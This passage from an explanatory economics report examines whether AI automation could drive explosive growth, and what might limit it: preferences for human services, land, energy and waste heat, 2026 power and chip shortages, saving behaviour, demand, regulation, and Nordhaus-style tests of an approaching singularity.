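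Growth could also rise sharply while many weak links remain. In the most extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and robots take on no new tasks. Output is then 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI and is growing by 15 percent a year, even though σ is 0.5. Almost none of this comes from faster research, which is still held back by physical tasks. Korinek and colleagues do not estimate how likely this scenario is, and Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable expectation for the next 10 to 15 years. Growth would slow again as the gains from cognitive automation ran out, unless machines had begun to do physical work by then.

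### Services that people want from people

Some jobs may stay with people even if machines can do them better. Chess programs have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, but fans still follow human tournaments. Jones and Tonetti include professional sport in their list of lasting human tasks, and Jones suggests in his slides that people may choose to value human art and music too. Customers may also prefer a human teacher, nurse or priest. Better AI does not remove this limit, because the person's involvement is part of what the customer pays for.

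The effect on growth depends on how people respond as machine-made goods become plentiful. Suppose people initially spend 5 percent of their budget on human services and 95 percent on machine-made goods. Suppose also that the elasticity of substitution between the two is one half and the quantity of human services is fixed.

| Quantity of machine-made goods | Share of spending on human services | Growth of total consumption if machine-made goods grow 30% a year |
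|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 28.5% |
| 19 | 50% | 15% |
| 100 | 84% | 4.8% |

If output of machine-made goods grew 30 percent a year, it would be 19 times as large after about ten years. Total consumption would by then have risen tenfold, and it could at most double again. A preference that looks minor today could therefore end explosive growth in consumption within a generation, though only after an enormous rise in living standards. People who provided these services would also earn a large and growing share of income, unlike workers in a fully automated economy.

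If the elasticity were above one, the share of spending on human services would shrink instead, and the limit would disappear. Past behaviour gives evidence for both possibilities. Lift operators, typists and travel agents were once common, and most customers gave them up when machines became cheaper and more convenient, but people have kept paying for live concerts despite a century of recorded music. Tastes could also change among people who grow up with capable machines, so present spending on human services is an unreliable guide to the size of the limit.

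A preference for human services differs from a task that machines cannot do because services such as live music are not needed to build machines. If machines could produce all capital goods by themselves, the stock of machines could keep growing as in the AK model, however much people wanted human services. If investment were a fifth of all spending and the output of capital goods grew by 30 percent a year, GDP would still grow by 6 percent a year after consumption had stopped rising. A task such as repairing power lines would limit growth much more tightly if only people could do it, because the machines would stop running without it.

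## How land, energy and materials limit growth

Machines that could repair their own power lines would still need land, electricity and metals. The copying argument for constant returns to capital assumes that investors can double these inputs along with the machines. Some of them cannot be doubled, since there is only one earth and it receives a fixed amount of sunlight. Economists use the term "fixed factor" for an input that investment cannot increase, and often use "land" as shorthand for all such inputs.

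### Solow's model with land in place of labour

Suppose machines have replaced workers completely, so that output depends only on technology A, capital K and a fixed amount of land W:

Y = A K^α W^(1−α)

This is the production function of the Solow model with land in place of labour. Doubling capital alone raises output by less than double, so returns to capital diminish even though no task needs a person. Under competition, landowners receive a fraction 1 − α of all income.

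As in Solow's model, if A grows at a rate g, output and capital end up growing at the same steady rate:

growth = g / (1 − α) = productivity growth / land's share of income

Under full automation, with productivity rising 1 percent a year and a land share of 5 percent, growth approaches 20 percent a year. In a Solow economy with a capital exponent of one third, the same productivity growth gives 1.5 percent. Full automation therefore raises long-run growth about thirteenfold, but growth settles at a constant rate instead of accelerating without limit. As in Solow's model, the saving rate does not affect this long-run rate.

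The approach to 20 percent is slow. Let z be output per unit of capital. Capital grows at sz − δ, and z grows at g − (1 − α)(sz − δ). The table uses the saving rate of 0.2 and depreciation rate of 0.05 from earlier examples, productivity growth of 1 percent a year, and a starting z of 0.35, so capital initially grows by 2 percent a year.

| Years after full automation | Output growth, no land needed | Output growth, land share 5% | Output growth, land share 10% |
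|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| 35 | 5.9% | 5.2% | 4.6% |
| 75 | 10.8% | 8.1% | 6.3% |
| 150 | 27% | 13% | 8.5% |
| Long run | no limit | 20% | 10% |

With a land share of 5 percent, growth takes about 180 years to reach 15 percent, and by then output is about 13 million times its starting level. Some other limit would probably have stopped growth long before that.

A small land share slows growth much less if machines are very productive from the start. With an initial z of 1.75, output grows by just under 30 percent a year at first. After twenty years, a land share of 5 percent has lowered growth only to 27 percent, and output has risen more than 270-fold.

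Automated research weakens the limit further, because productivity would then improve faster as capital accumulated. If machines do all the research, the earlier condition for an explosion implies that output becomes infinite in a finite time unless land's share is at least λ/β, or about one third. Erdil and Besiroglu get almost the same threshold, 32 percent. The explosive-growth argument can therefore still hold when some other inputs are fixed, provided that their share is small enough, capital can keep replacing them, and they don't hold back research itself.

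Land also affects wages. If robots are perfect substitutes for people and only the robots improve, wages fall, because more machines share the same land and an extra worker adds less. If robots are imperfect substitutes, Trammell and Korinek find that wages rise only when α is greater than ρ, the substitution parameter introduced earlier. This means the elasticity of substitution between robots and people must be below one divided by land's share. With a land share of 5 percent, it must be below 20, so wages can rise even when robots are close substitutes for people. With a share of 20 percent, it must be below 5.

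### When capital replaces land poorly

The Cobb-Douglas function assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly one between capital and land. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz discussed a harsher case in 2019, in which the fixed factor, here land, is a gross complement. Output then has a ceiling, however many machines people build. As machines become plentiful, landowners' share of income rises towards 100 percent.

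The height of the ceiling follows from the formula for weak links, with land as the weak link. If land initially earns 5 percent of income and everything else becomes unlimited, output rises by a factor of

20^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is now the elasticity between land and the other inputs. The factor is 3.6 when σ is 0.3, 20 when σ is one half and 160,000 when σ is 0.8. An elasticity only a little below one thus leaves room for an enormous expansion, while a low one stops growth soon after it has begun.

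Technology can raise the limit on output by making better use of land, as better seeds and taller buildings have done. If the maximum output per hectare rises by 2 percent a year, total output can grow at the same rate in the long run. Growth in rich countries now depends on output per worker in roughly the same way.

### Whether the resource share would stay low

Natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income, and the share is not rising appreciably, according to work by Maya Eden and Kevin Kuruc that Trammell and Korinek cite. Trammell and Korinek think a hard resource limit is unlikely to bind in the foreseeable future, but they also think it is too optimistic to assume that resources will not slow growth at all. They therefore use the Cobb-Douglas case as a middle course.

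A low and stable share fits an elasticity of about one. But it also fits a lower elasticity if people have offset scarcity by finding new deposits and learning to use resources more sparingly. The difference matters for an economy whose capital stock grows a hundredfold in twenty years, because discoveries and resource savings that kept pace with growth of 3 percent a year might not keep pace with 25 percent.

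Automation could also directly raise the share of costs that goes to land, energy and materials. Most income today pays for people's time. If machines did the same work for much less, land, energy and materials would make up more of the remaining cost, just as live concerts became more expensive relative to factory goods. How far this would go depends partly on how much energy the machines use. Erdil and Besiroglu's deliberately cautious estimate of the cost of a digital worker included $30,000 for a chip's electricity over three years, the same amount as for the chip itself. But much of an electricity bill pays for power stations and cables, and investment can increase the supply of both.

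Today's share of 5 percent is therefore a reasonable starting value but a poor forecast. If productivity grows by 1 percent a year, a share of 20 percent would limit long-run growth to 5 percent a year, and a share of one third to 3 percent.

### How long energy would last

Metals seem less of a problem than energy. Trammell and Korinek argue that the rare-earth metals used in electronics should not hold growth back permanently as long as there is enough energy to mine and refine them, because they occur at low concentrations throughout the earth's crust. People can also recycle metals, but they cannot reuse burned fuel.

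People use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the earth's surface. Fast growth would use up that margin quickly. If energy use grows at a constant annual rate, the number of years it takes to rise 5,000-fold is the logarithm of 5,000 divided by the logarithm of one plus that rate. Capturing all the sunlight would mean covering the oceans and every field, so the table also shows a hundredfold rise. Solar panels could supply that much if they covered a tenth of the earth's surface, or about a third of the area of all land, and turned a fifth of the light into electricity.

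| Growth of energy use per year | Time to rise 100-fold | Time to rise 5,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 203 years | 375 years |
| 3.6% | 130 years | 241 years |
| 30% | 18 years | 32 years |

Growth of 2.3 percent a year means roughly a tenfold rise each century. The middle row shows the growth in world electricity demand that the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, forecast for 2026 in *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*.

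At 30 percent annual growth, the size of the limit makes little difference to when growth would reach it. Erdil and Besiroglu's figures allow energy use to rise only about 1,000-fold, which would take 26 years instead of 32. They also estimated that built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If built-up land grew in proportion to output, it would cover all habitable land in about 16 years.

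They concluded that output could grow at least a hundredfold even without efficiency gains, and that this leaves room for explosive growth if the transition to full automation takes 20 years or less. Speed matters because an economy that accelerates gradually can still be growing much more slowly than 30 percent a year when its output has risen a hundredfold. With a 5 percent land share and 1 percent productivity growth, it would be growing by less than 9 percent a year at that point. Physical limits are therefore more likely to stop a gradual acceleration before growth reaches 30 percent than to prevent a sudden one.

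Erdil and Besiroglu also tried to estimate the risk of a limit nobody has thought of. World growth has become about 30 times faster since people took up farming, and one new obstacle appeared in that time, when population stopped rising with output. A statistical rule for such sparse records gives a 40 percent chance that another obstacle will appear before growth becomes ten times faster again. They settled on a much lower figure, partly because rapidly building digital workers could bring explosive growth for a while even if some input were fixed, and they judged it "unlikely" that fixed inputs would block explosive growth. The 40 percent mainly reflects ignorance, because it is based on only one past obstacle.

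### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. At present this adds about 0.04 watts per square metre, averaged over the earth's surface, which is too little to affect the global climate much. If energy use rose a hundredfold and the energy came from nuclear reactors, waste heat would add about 4 watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would add about as much heating, which climate scientists expect to warm the planet by about 3 degrees Celsius.

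If reactors supplied as much energy as sunlight delivers to the earth's surface, the planet would have to radiate nearly twice as much heat into space as it does now. The heat a planet radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, and by that rule the average surface temperature would rise from about 15°C to about 60°C.

Solar power largely avoids this problem, since most of the light that falls on a panel would have warmed the ground anyway. Dark panels in a bright desert are an exception, because they absorb more heat than the sand they cover. But solar power needs a great deal of land, while nuclear power needs very little. An economy on earth could therefore move away from the limit on heat only by moving closer to the limit on land, and vice versa.

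Moving industry into space would relieve both. The sun gives off about four billion times as much energy as reaches the earth's surface. But at 30 percent growth a year, an economy that already used all the sunlight on earth would need the sun's entire output after another 84 years. Erdil and Besiroglu note that the speed of light also limits how fast anyone can reach new space. The volume within reach grows at most with the cube of time, so after a century of expansion it would be growing by only 3 percent a year, and the rate would keep falling.

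### Whether output can grow without energy

GDP measures the value of goods and services, so an economy can grow without using more energy if it produces more value from each unit it uses. A better medicine may take no more energy to make than a worse one. The growth rate of output is roughly the growth rate of energy use plus that of output per unit of energy.

In recent decades, world output per unit of energy has risen by only 1 or 2 percent a year. If it rose by 2 percent a year, output growth of 30 percent would still require energy use to grow by about 27 percent, and energy use would match the sunlight after 35 years instead of 32. To keep output growing by 30 percent a year with constant energy use, output per unit of energy would also have to rise by 30 percent a year.

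AI software has improved faster than that, with the computation needed for a given capability roughly halving each year. An economy that consisted mostly of software might grow for a long time on a fixed supply of energy. But people also want food, warm houses and travel, and if these are gross complements to software, spending would shift towards them as software became cheap. Physics sets a minimum on the energy they need; for example, no furnace design can eliminate the heat required to melt a tonne of steel.

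The Cobb-Douglas function has no such minimums. In the economy with a land share of 5 percent, output after 150 years is 185,000 times its starting level, with the same land and sunlight. That might be possible if most of the gain came from better designs and digital services, but not if it required 185,000 times as much steel. For physical goods, the elasticity of substitution between energy and capital must eventually fall below one. An automated economy might therefore approach growth of 20 percent a year for a time, but it probably could not sustain that rate forever.

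### Power and chip shortages in 2026

Most of the shortages that held back AI companies in 2026 were temporary, because they were shortages of things people know how to make. Such shortages delay the returns to capital, whereas a permanent limit lowers them.

In its World Energy Outlook of November 2026, the IEA projected that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, as reported in Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Doubling in five years is growth of about 15 percent a year, half the threshold for explosive growth. That much electricity would be about a millionth of the solar energy that reaches the earth's surface in a year, so sunlight cannot limit data centres this decade.

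The immediate problem is getting electricity to the sites. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) describes power grids, not AI chips, as the real bottleneck. It reports that the Outlook counted 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts. If they ran at that capacity all year, those sites would use almost 440 terawatt-hours.

Chips are also in short supply. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory and advanced packaging as bottlenecks, over a timeline of up to six years. Advanced packaging joins processors and memory closely enough to exchange data quickly. Because of these bottlenecks, the agency kept its central projection for data centres in 2030 close to the one it made in 2025.

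Five large technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, mostly in data centres, and the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* projected that the sum would rise by another 75 percent in 2026, so money was not the obstacle. Data centres' electricity use grew by 17 percent in 2025, compared with 3 percent for all electricity use. In the short run, the parts of a data centre are strong complements, because a finished building full of processors produces nothing without a power supply.

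Over a few years, companies can find substitutes. Some American developers responded to slow grid connections by generating power from natural gas on site. This moved part of the shortage to the gas turbine industry, where orders for turbines to power data centres rose 70 percent in 2025, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. The IEA estimated that such on-site plants could eventually supply data centres with 15 to 27 gigawatts.

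Rules and operating practices cause some of the wait for grid connections. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* found that projects with a combined capacity of more than 2,500 gigawatts, including wind and solar farms, batteries and data centres, were stuck in connection queues worldwide. Up to 1,600 gigawatts of this could be connected in the near term if grid operators installed equipment that lets existing lines carry more power and regulators allowed more flexible connections.

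The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* treats the bottlenecks as temporary. It says they make the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely, but that investment in relieving them could lead to higher electricity demand after 2030. The bottlenecks therefore matter for forecasts of explosive growth in the late 2020s, but have little bearing on forecasts of it in the 2050s.

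Temporary shortages could still recur as long as growth stayed fast. At 30 percent growth, an economy whose energy use rose in step with output would have to double its electricity supply every 2.6 years, compared with about every 20 years at the 2026 rate. If a transformer took four years to arrive, the economy would be 2.9 times as large on delivery as when the buyer placed the order. Manufacturers would have to build factories for customers who did not yet exist, and one industry that expected less growth could hold up the others.

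Robots could shorten many of these waits by building turbine factories and stringing power lines day and night. But they would first have to be good at construction work, and the first large wave of robots would depend on grids and factories that people had built at the old pace.

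## How saving, investment and demand limit growth

People have to give up some consumption to build new grids and factories. In most of the earlier examples, they save a fifth of output regardless of their income or the return on capital. An automated economy would raise that return and change who receives the income, so saving could change too. The argument for explosive growth depends on people continuing to reinvest and on there being demand for what the machines make.

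### How households respond to higher returns

A higher return on capital encourages saving, because each unit of consumption given up today buys more later. But it also makes the owners of capital richer, so they can afford to consume more now. Which effect is stronger depends on θ, households' aversion to uneven consumption. In the AK economy with A at 0.35 and the earlier values for depreciation and impatience (δ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.02), households with a θ of 2 save 54 percent of their income. If A is higher, they save a little less, but never less than 50 percent. With a θ of 14, they save 20 percent when A is 0.35, and the share falls towards 7 percent as A rises.

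Saving can therefore fall a long way while investment per unit of capital, sA, still rises. Trammell and Korinek use this to argue that lower saving could not stop growth accelerating. Consumption grows at (A − δ − ρ)/θ, so if θ is fixed and A keeps rising, consumption growth has no upper limit, and output has to keep up with it. Even with a θ of 14 and A rising by 2 percent a year, consumption growth would rise from 2 percent a year to 4.5 percent after 35 years and 30 percent after 125.

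For growth to stay at 2 percent, θ would have to rise from 14 to about 32 in the first 35 years, while consumption only doubled, and then keep rising without limit. With a θ of 32, consuming 1 percent more makes a further unit of consumption worth about 27 percent less, so people would have to become almost indifferent to further gains as they got richer.

Automation also moves income from workers to owners of capital. Trammell and Korinek cite work by Andrew Berg and co-authors, who stress that people living mainly on capital income now save a larger share of their income than people living on wages. This shift in income would therefore raise saving. But the argument treats the economy as if one family made all the decisions and cared about its descendants as much as itself.

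### When the young save and the old own the machines

Overlapping-generations models, in which young and old people live at the same time, give very different results. In the simplest version, people work and save when young, then retire and consume everything they own, so all investment comes out of wages.

Suppose the workers of each generation earn 100 units, and each unit of capital produces 10 units over a generation before wearing out. Output is then 100 + 10K, where K is the number of units of capital. If the young save 40 percent of their wages, the next generation has 40 units of capital, and so does every later one. The table compares this economy with one in which families save a fifth of all their income, including income from capital.

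| Generation | Output if the young save 40% of wages | Output if families save 20% of all income |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 500 | 1,100 |
| 3 | 500 | 2,300 |
| 4 | 500 | 4,700 |

An economy can have constant returns to capital and still not grow in the long run. *Automation, Stagnation, and the Implications of a Robot Tax* (Gasteiger and Prettner, 2022) describes an automated economy in which production takes the AK form but long-run growth is zero, because automation holds down the wages that pay for investment. *Finite Lifetimes and Growth* (Jones and Manuelli, 1990) had already shown that growth stops in any economy where the young buy the capital stock from the old, if there is a single kind of good and no increasing returns. The young eventually cannot afford to buy a larger capital stock.

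They also found that the economy can avoid stagnation if capital goods become cheaper fast enough relative to consumption goods, because the same wages then buy more and more capital. In the example, if the price of machines halved each generation, 40 units of saving would buy twice as many machines as in the generation before. The price of computing has been falling much faster than that, which makes permanent stagnation less likely.

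Better machines can make later generations worse off. *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (Sachs and Kotlikoff, 2012) models an economy in which machines replace unskilled young workers but make skilled older workers more productive. The young divide their savings between machines and training. When machines become ten times as productive, output jumps from 18.1 to 51.9, but the wage of the young falls by half. They therefore invest less, and two generations later output has fallen back to 22.7.

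Output is still a quarter higher than before the improvement, and people consume more in old age than earlier generations did. But they consume 60 percent less when young, and by the model's measure their lifetime welfare is about 20 percent lower. The only generation that gains is the one that already owned the machines when they improved.

In Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues (2015), in *Robots Are Us*, output can end up below its starting level. High-tech workers write software, which works with physical capital to produce goods. At first each generation has to write all its software again. Then 70 percent of it starts to survive into the next generation, so programmers compete with the work of their predecessors. The outcome depends on how much the young save:

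| Change from the starting level | Young save 20% | Young save 85% |
|---|---|---|
| National income at its peak | +7.8% | +25.6% |
| National income in the long run | −4.2% | +16.8% |
| Wages in the long run | −24.8% | −2.2% |
| Physical capital in the long run | −65% | −36% |

Physical capital shrinks partly because wages fall and partly because savers buy the rights to old software instead of new equipment. If software could fully replace equipment, the loss would disappear.

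A simpler model in *Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015) shows how the size of the improvement matters. In this model, robots produce goods without workers, while ordinary machines need workers to run them. When robots improve, investors move money out of ordinary machines and into robots, and wages fall. If the capital exponent in ordinary production is one third and the young save less than half their wages, better robots make later generations worse off.

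Suppose they save a fifth. In the model, if the amount a robot produces over a generation rises from 3 times its cost to 5 times, total output eventually falls by 3 percent. If it rises to 20 times the cost instead, output ends up 21 percent higher. Later generations are worse off in both cases, and more so after the larger improvement, because their wages fall further. In a version with two kinds of goods, a large enough improvement can leave later generations better off, and the economy may then grow indefinitely.

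All these losses depend on owners consuming their wealth. Benzell and colleagues say that output would not fall if each generation cared enough about the next. But they consider the evidence against such altruism very strong, citing several studies that Kotlikoff co-wrote. People still leave wealth behind for other reasons, such as dying sooner than they expected.

A few persistent savers could restart growth. Let A be 0.35 again, and suppose that families who own 1 percent of the capital reinvest half of what it earns, while everyone else keeps their capital constant. The savers' capital grows by 12.5 percent a year, and after about 39 years they own half of the total. From then on, their saving largely determines how fast the economy grows. Low saving by most people would therefore delay growth and concentrate wealth, but it would stop growth only if nearly everyone saved little or taxes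 prevented the savers from accumulating capital.

Governments could also move income back to the young. In Sachs and Kotlikoff's example, when machines suddenly become more productive, the government takes some of them from the old generation and pays most of the income they produce to each new generation. The economy ends up with almost four times as many machines as it would have otherwise, and every generation is better off than before the improvement. Jones and Manuelli found that redistribution to the young can produce growth even when an income tax pays for it.

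### How fast machines can multiply

However much people save, machines can only multiply as fast as they can produce more machines. If a machine takes 1/A years to produce its own value, growth cannot exceed A − δ, even when people invest everything. Construction time lowers the limit further. When machines take T years to build, those that arrive today depend on what people could afford to order T years ago, when the economy was smaller. The growth rate g then satisfies

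g = sAe^(−gT) − δ

The table uses depreciation of 5 percent a year.

| Time a machine takes to produce its own value | Growth if people invest 20% | Growth if they invest everything | Growth if they invest everything and construction takes two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | −3% | 5% | 4% |
| 3 years | 1.7% | 28% | 18% |
| 1 year | 15% | 95% | 40% |
| 6 months | 35% | 195% | 58% |

An economy whose machines need ten years to produce their own value cannot grow explosively, however much it saves. Construction time matters most when machines are very productive. If the time a machine needs to produce its own value falls from a year to six months, the growth rate doubles when machines can be built instantly, but rises by less than half when they take two years to build.

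Erdil and Besiroglu allowed for delays by assuming that investment adjusts gradually to the amount people save. In their economy of digital workers, a saving rate of 20 percent produces growth of 30 percent a year without delays. If investment lags by a little over three years on average, their formula gives growth of 18.5 percent. They thought this reduction was small compared with the other uncertainties, but it takes growth well below their threshold. People would have to save 40 percent of output to bring growth back to 30 percent.

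Expanding quickly also costs more per machine. Firms have to interrupt production to install equipment, and they have to pay more to suppliers who are already busy, as buyers of chips and turbines found in 2026. Economists call these adjustment costs. If they rise with the square of the pace of expansion, doubling an already high growth rate requires machines to become about four times as productive.

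Erdil and Besiroglu reply that China sustained growth of around 10 percent a year and once reached about 15 percent, so explosive growth would need only twice the pace of China's best year, and AI would help achieve it. China's record shows that an economy can build much faster than rich countries do now. But China could buy or copy equipment that foreign firms had already developed, and much of the world economy was growing more slowly and competing less for the same supplies. A fully automated world economy would have no outside suppliers.

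### Whether anyone would buy the output

Even if firms could build machines that quickly, they would need customers for the output. In 2020, Thomas Gries and Wim Naudé argued that automation could make incomes so unequal that weak demand would hold back output and growth would stagnate. The worry is that workers without wages could not buy what the machines produce. *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024) cites this argument as a reason to doubt that automating the production of goods would bring explosive growth.

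Samuel Hammond made a similar objection in his article for the Foundation for American Innovation. If owners spent all their income on more capital, he wrote, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse, leaving the equivalent of China's empty "ghost cities". The economist Diane Coyle asks what the extra output would be for. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), published by the Bennett School of Public Policy, she points out that almost all economic studies of AI look at productivity, although growth comes from satisfying human needs and wants.

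An economy of robots that build only robots is a test of these objections. Suppose 100 robots build 35 new ones in a year and 5 wear out. The owners buy all the new robots, and the national accounts count the purchases as investment. GDP grows by 30 percent a year, although nobody consumes more than before. Low consumption therefore does not by itself create a shortage of demand, because investment is also spending.

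But the owners buy robots for what they expect them to make eventually. If they plan to switch the robots to building houses or developing medicines after ten years, they will have almost fourteen times as many robots to do that work. If nobody will ever want anything the robots can make, the robots are worthless, and so is the growth in their number. Owners who realised this would stop buying, so Hammond's overproduction would result from owners misjudging future demand.

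The eventual buyers do not have to be workers. The money from a firm's sales becomes somebody's income. A few very rich owners could spend it on private spacecraft or medical research, or a government could tax it and spend it on an army. Inequality would change what the economy produced and who benefited, but it would keep total output down permanently only if the people with the income persistently failed to spend or invest it.

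Demand can easily fall short of output for a few years. If workers lose their jobs and cut their spending before anyone else spends more, firms are left with unsold goods and put off investment. One scenario Coyle discusses combines growth of 15.4 percent a year with unemployment of 12 percent overall and 18 percent among people who do cognitive work. She describes such scenarios as a supply-side approach, and they leave open who would buy all the output. Hammond regards shortages of demand as temporary, because governments and central banks can raise spending.

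In an AK economy, a slump permanently lowers the path of output, just as a war does. If growth is 30 percent a year and a slump halves investment for three years, output at every later date is 35 percent lower than it would have been. But the economy reaches any given level of output only about 20 months later than it would have without the slump.

Demand could limit growth permanently only if people ran out of things they want. Trammell and Korinek's argument about saving depends on the same condition. Someone who gains almost nothing from further consumption has little reason to buy more now or to save in order to consume more later.

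Coyle expects AI's share of GDP to shrink as its products become cheap, as happened with electricity and printing, so AI in particular might stop driving growth. In the mid-nineteenth century, people had to work about three hours to buy an hour of good reading light. By the late twentieth, they had to work less than half a second. Electricity generation is now only about 2 percent of British GDP, and printing is 0.5 percent. As AI's share shrinks, she expects people to place more value on human relationships and handmade things.

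This is a strong argument against assuming that cheap AI services would dominate the economy. But electric light did only one job, and people had to find the next source of growth themselves. Machines that could do any work could also supply whatever people wanted next, except where customers insisted on a person. Coyle's objection depends on how much customers would insist on that, as with the human services discussed earlier.

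### Regulation and political resistance

People might also use the law to stop machines from taking over. Erdil and Besiroglu write that governments could restrict the computing power that companies use to train AI systems, forbid AI from working unsupervised in places such as courts and hospitals, or use copyright law to deny developers the data they need.

Such rules could slow growth or cap output. Take the economy where machines need a year to produce their own value and people invest everything. A permit that took three years to get would lengthen construction time from two years to five, cutting growth from 40 percent to 24 percent. A rule that kept people in charge of some tasks would make those tasks a weak link. If a quarter of tasks needed a person and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were one third, output could never exceed eight times what people could produce without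 automation, which would allow at most eight years of 30 percent growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu nevertheless think regulation is "unlikely" to prevent explosive growth, by which they mean a probability of 10 to 33 percent. The most advanced systems need large data centres, which governments can find and control. But better software keeps reducing the computing power needed, so enforcement would require more and more surveillance. They expect governments to want AI for its economic and military value, and compare the likely result to nuclear arms control, which slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it.

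Their historical example is Britain's attempt to keep its industrial technology to itself. From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted machinery exports, but people smuggled out machines and blueprints until the government gave up. This shows how hard it is to stop a technology from spreading abroad. It is weaker evidence about whether a country can restrict a technology at home, where officials can inspect factories and refuse permits. Many countries have limited nuclear power this way, even though it is valuable.

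Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that rules were slowing investment in AI without stopping it. Inflexible rules were one reason for long queues for grid connections, but the largest technology companies kept investing heavily. That investment had not yet put most people out of work, and resistance could become much stronger if it did, or if an AI system caused a disaster.

Restrictions would also have to cover most of the world. Suppose a country with 1 percent of world output allowed full automation and grew by 30 percent a year while the rest of the world grew by 3 percent. Its output would match the rest of the world's in about 20 years. Other governments could slow it by refusing to sell it chips and machinery, but they would have to keep cooperating while it offered higher and higher prices.

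## What economic data and forecasts showed by late 2026

No economy had automated all its work by late 2026, so economists could only look for signs that one was moving towards AK conditions. In the AK + BL economy described earlier, capital's share of income rises from 26 percent to 97 percent as capital accumulates. Output per hour of work also rises, because machines add output without adding hours. Because capital and labour are gross substitutes, firms' total spending on machines rises when machines get cheaper. If machines keep improving, each unit of capital earns more, and interest rates should rise with the return on capital.

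Each of these signs can have other causes. Capital's share also rises when firms face less competition, productivity can speed up after any important invention, and heavy government borrowing can push up interest rates. Several signs appearing together would be better evidence than any one alone.

### Nordhaus's six tests

William Nordhaus made the first systematic attempt to look for signs of an approaching singularity, which he defined as economic growth above 20 percent a year, in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). To see what would precede one, he simulated an economy with a constant workforce in which capital becomes 10 percent more productive each year and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1.25. In the simulation, growth passes 20 percent when capital's share of income passes about 80 percent, and it "goes off the charts" after about 70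 years.

He then checked American data. The results in the table come from the January 2017 draft of Nordhaus's article.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one | Close to one, and too uncertain to place on either side | Ambiguous |
| Faster productivity growth | A peak in the 1950s, then 1.0 percent a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
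| Rising capital share | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, reaching 80 percent around 2100 |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | Ratio of capital to output falling slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital, such as computers and software, a rising share of all capital | Rising, although the share of computers had recently fallen | Positive, but more than a century away |
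| Unmeasured gains from information technology showing up as productivity growth in other industries | No broad increase up to 2014 | Negative |

Nordhaus also examined 89 categories of consumer spending back to 1929. Products whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of spending, as Baumol's cost disease implies, but this slowed the growth of total consumption by only about 0.1 percent a year.

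Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. The tests support that conclusion for the years they cover, but the dates in the table are much less reliable. He got them by extending past trends, which he called "clearly a primitive exercise", and a steady trend is a poor basis for predicting an acceleration.

### The tests in 2026

Researchers at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, including Trammell, now update a similar set of tests every month in *Tracking the economic singularity*, which keeps three of Nordhaus's six signs and adds others. The lab dropped the ratio of capital to output because it could move either way. The ratio may rise while companies accumulate chips that don't yet raise output much, but it falls once machines do most of the work and keep improving, because each unit of capital then produces more.

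For each of 12 indicators, the researchers use data up to 2019 to estimate how much it normally varies around its 2010 level. They call a recent value strong evidence if it is in the top 5 percent of that range, and mild evidence if it is in the next 15 percent. On 1 July 2026 the ratings were:

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
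| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research capital; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, total factor productivity, output per hour and energy use; two measures of capital's share along whole supply chains |

The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation". Six of the 12 indicators rated as mild or strong, compared with the two or three that would be expected if nothing unusual were happening. But several of the indicators overlap, and the method compares today's values with the level of 2010. An indicator that had been rising for decades can rate as strong just by continuing to rise, and this applies to both of the indicators that did.

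The supply-chain measures are closest to a direct test of the AK model. They trace a dollar spent on a product, such as electronics, back through every supplier to calculate how much goes to owners of capital instead of workers. If owners of capital received the whole dollar in some industry, machines would be reproducing themselves without people. Capital's share for electronics was flat or slightly falling, and the highest share in any industry was below its peak from earlier this century.

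### American growth and the data-centre boom

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that American output was growing at around its historical average rate in the middle of 2026, and growth in output per hour showed no break from recent levels. One reason may be that AI had not yet spread far. According to Census Bureau figures that Korinek and colleagues cite, 18 percent of American firms, employing 32 percent of workers, used AI in late 2025.

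Capital's share of income was still rising, as AK growth would require, but the rise began long before companies used AI widely. Nordhaus noted that some economists attributed much of the earlier rise to housing or measurement errors. A fall in labour's share without faster productivity growth shows that income is moving from workers to owners, but it is weak evidence that machines have removed the need for workers.

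Companies were also spending heavily on data centres, but an investment boom does not show that returns to capital are constant. GDP includes the cost of a data centre when companies build it, even if it never earns anything. More investment also raises growth for a while in every model discussed so far. If capital is worth about three years' output, investing an extra 1 percent of output raises growth by 0.35 percentage points in the AK model and by about 0.12 points at first in a Solow economy with a capital exponent of one third. The difference is much smaller than the normal variation in growth from year to year. The two models diverge only over decades, as the extra growth fades in the Solow economy but continues in the AK model, which is why past tests of the AK model needed such long records.

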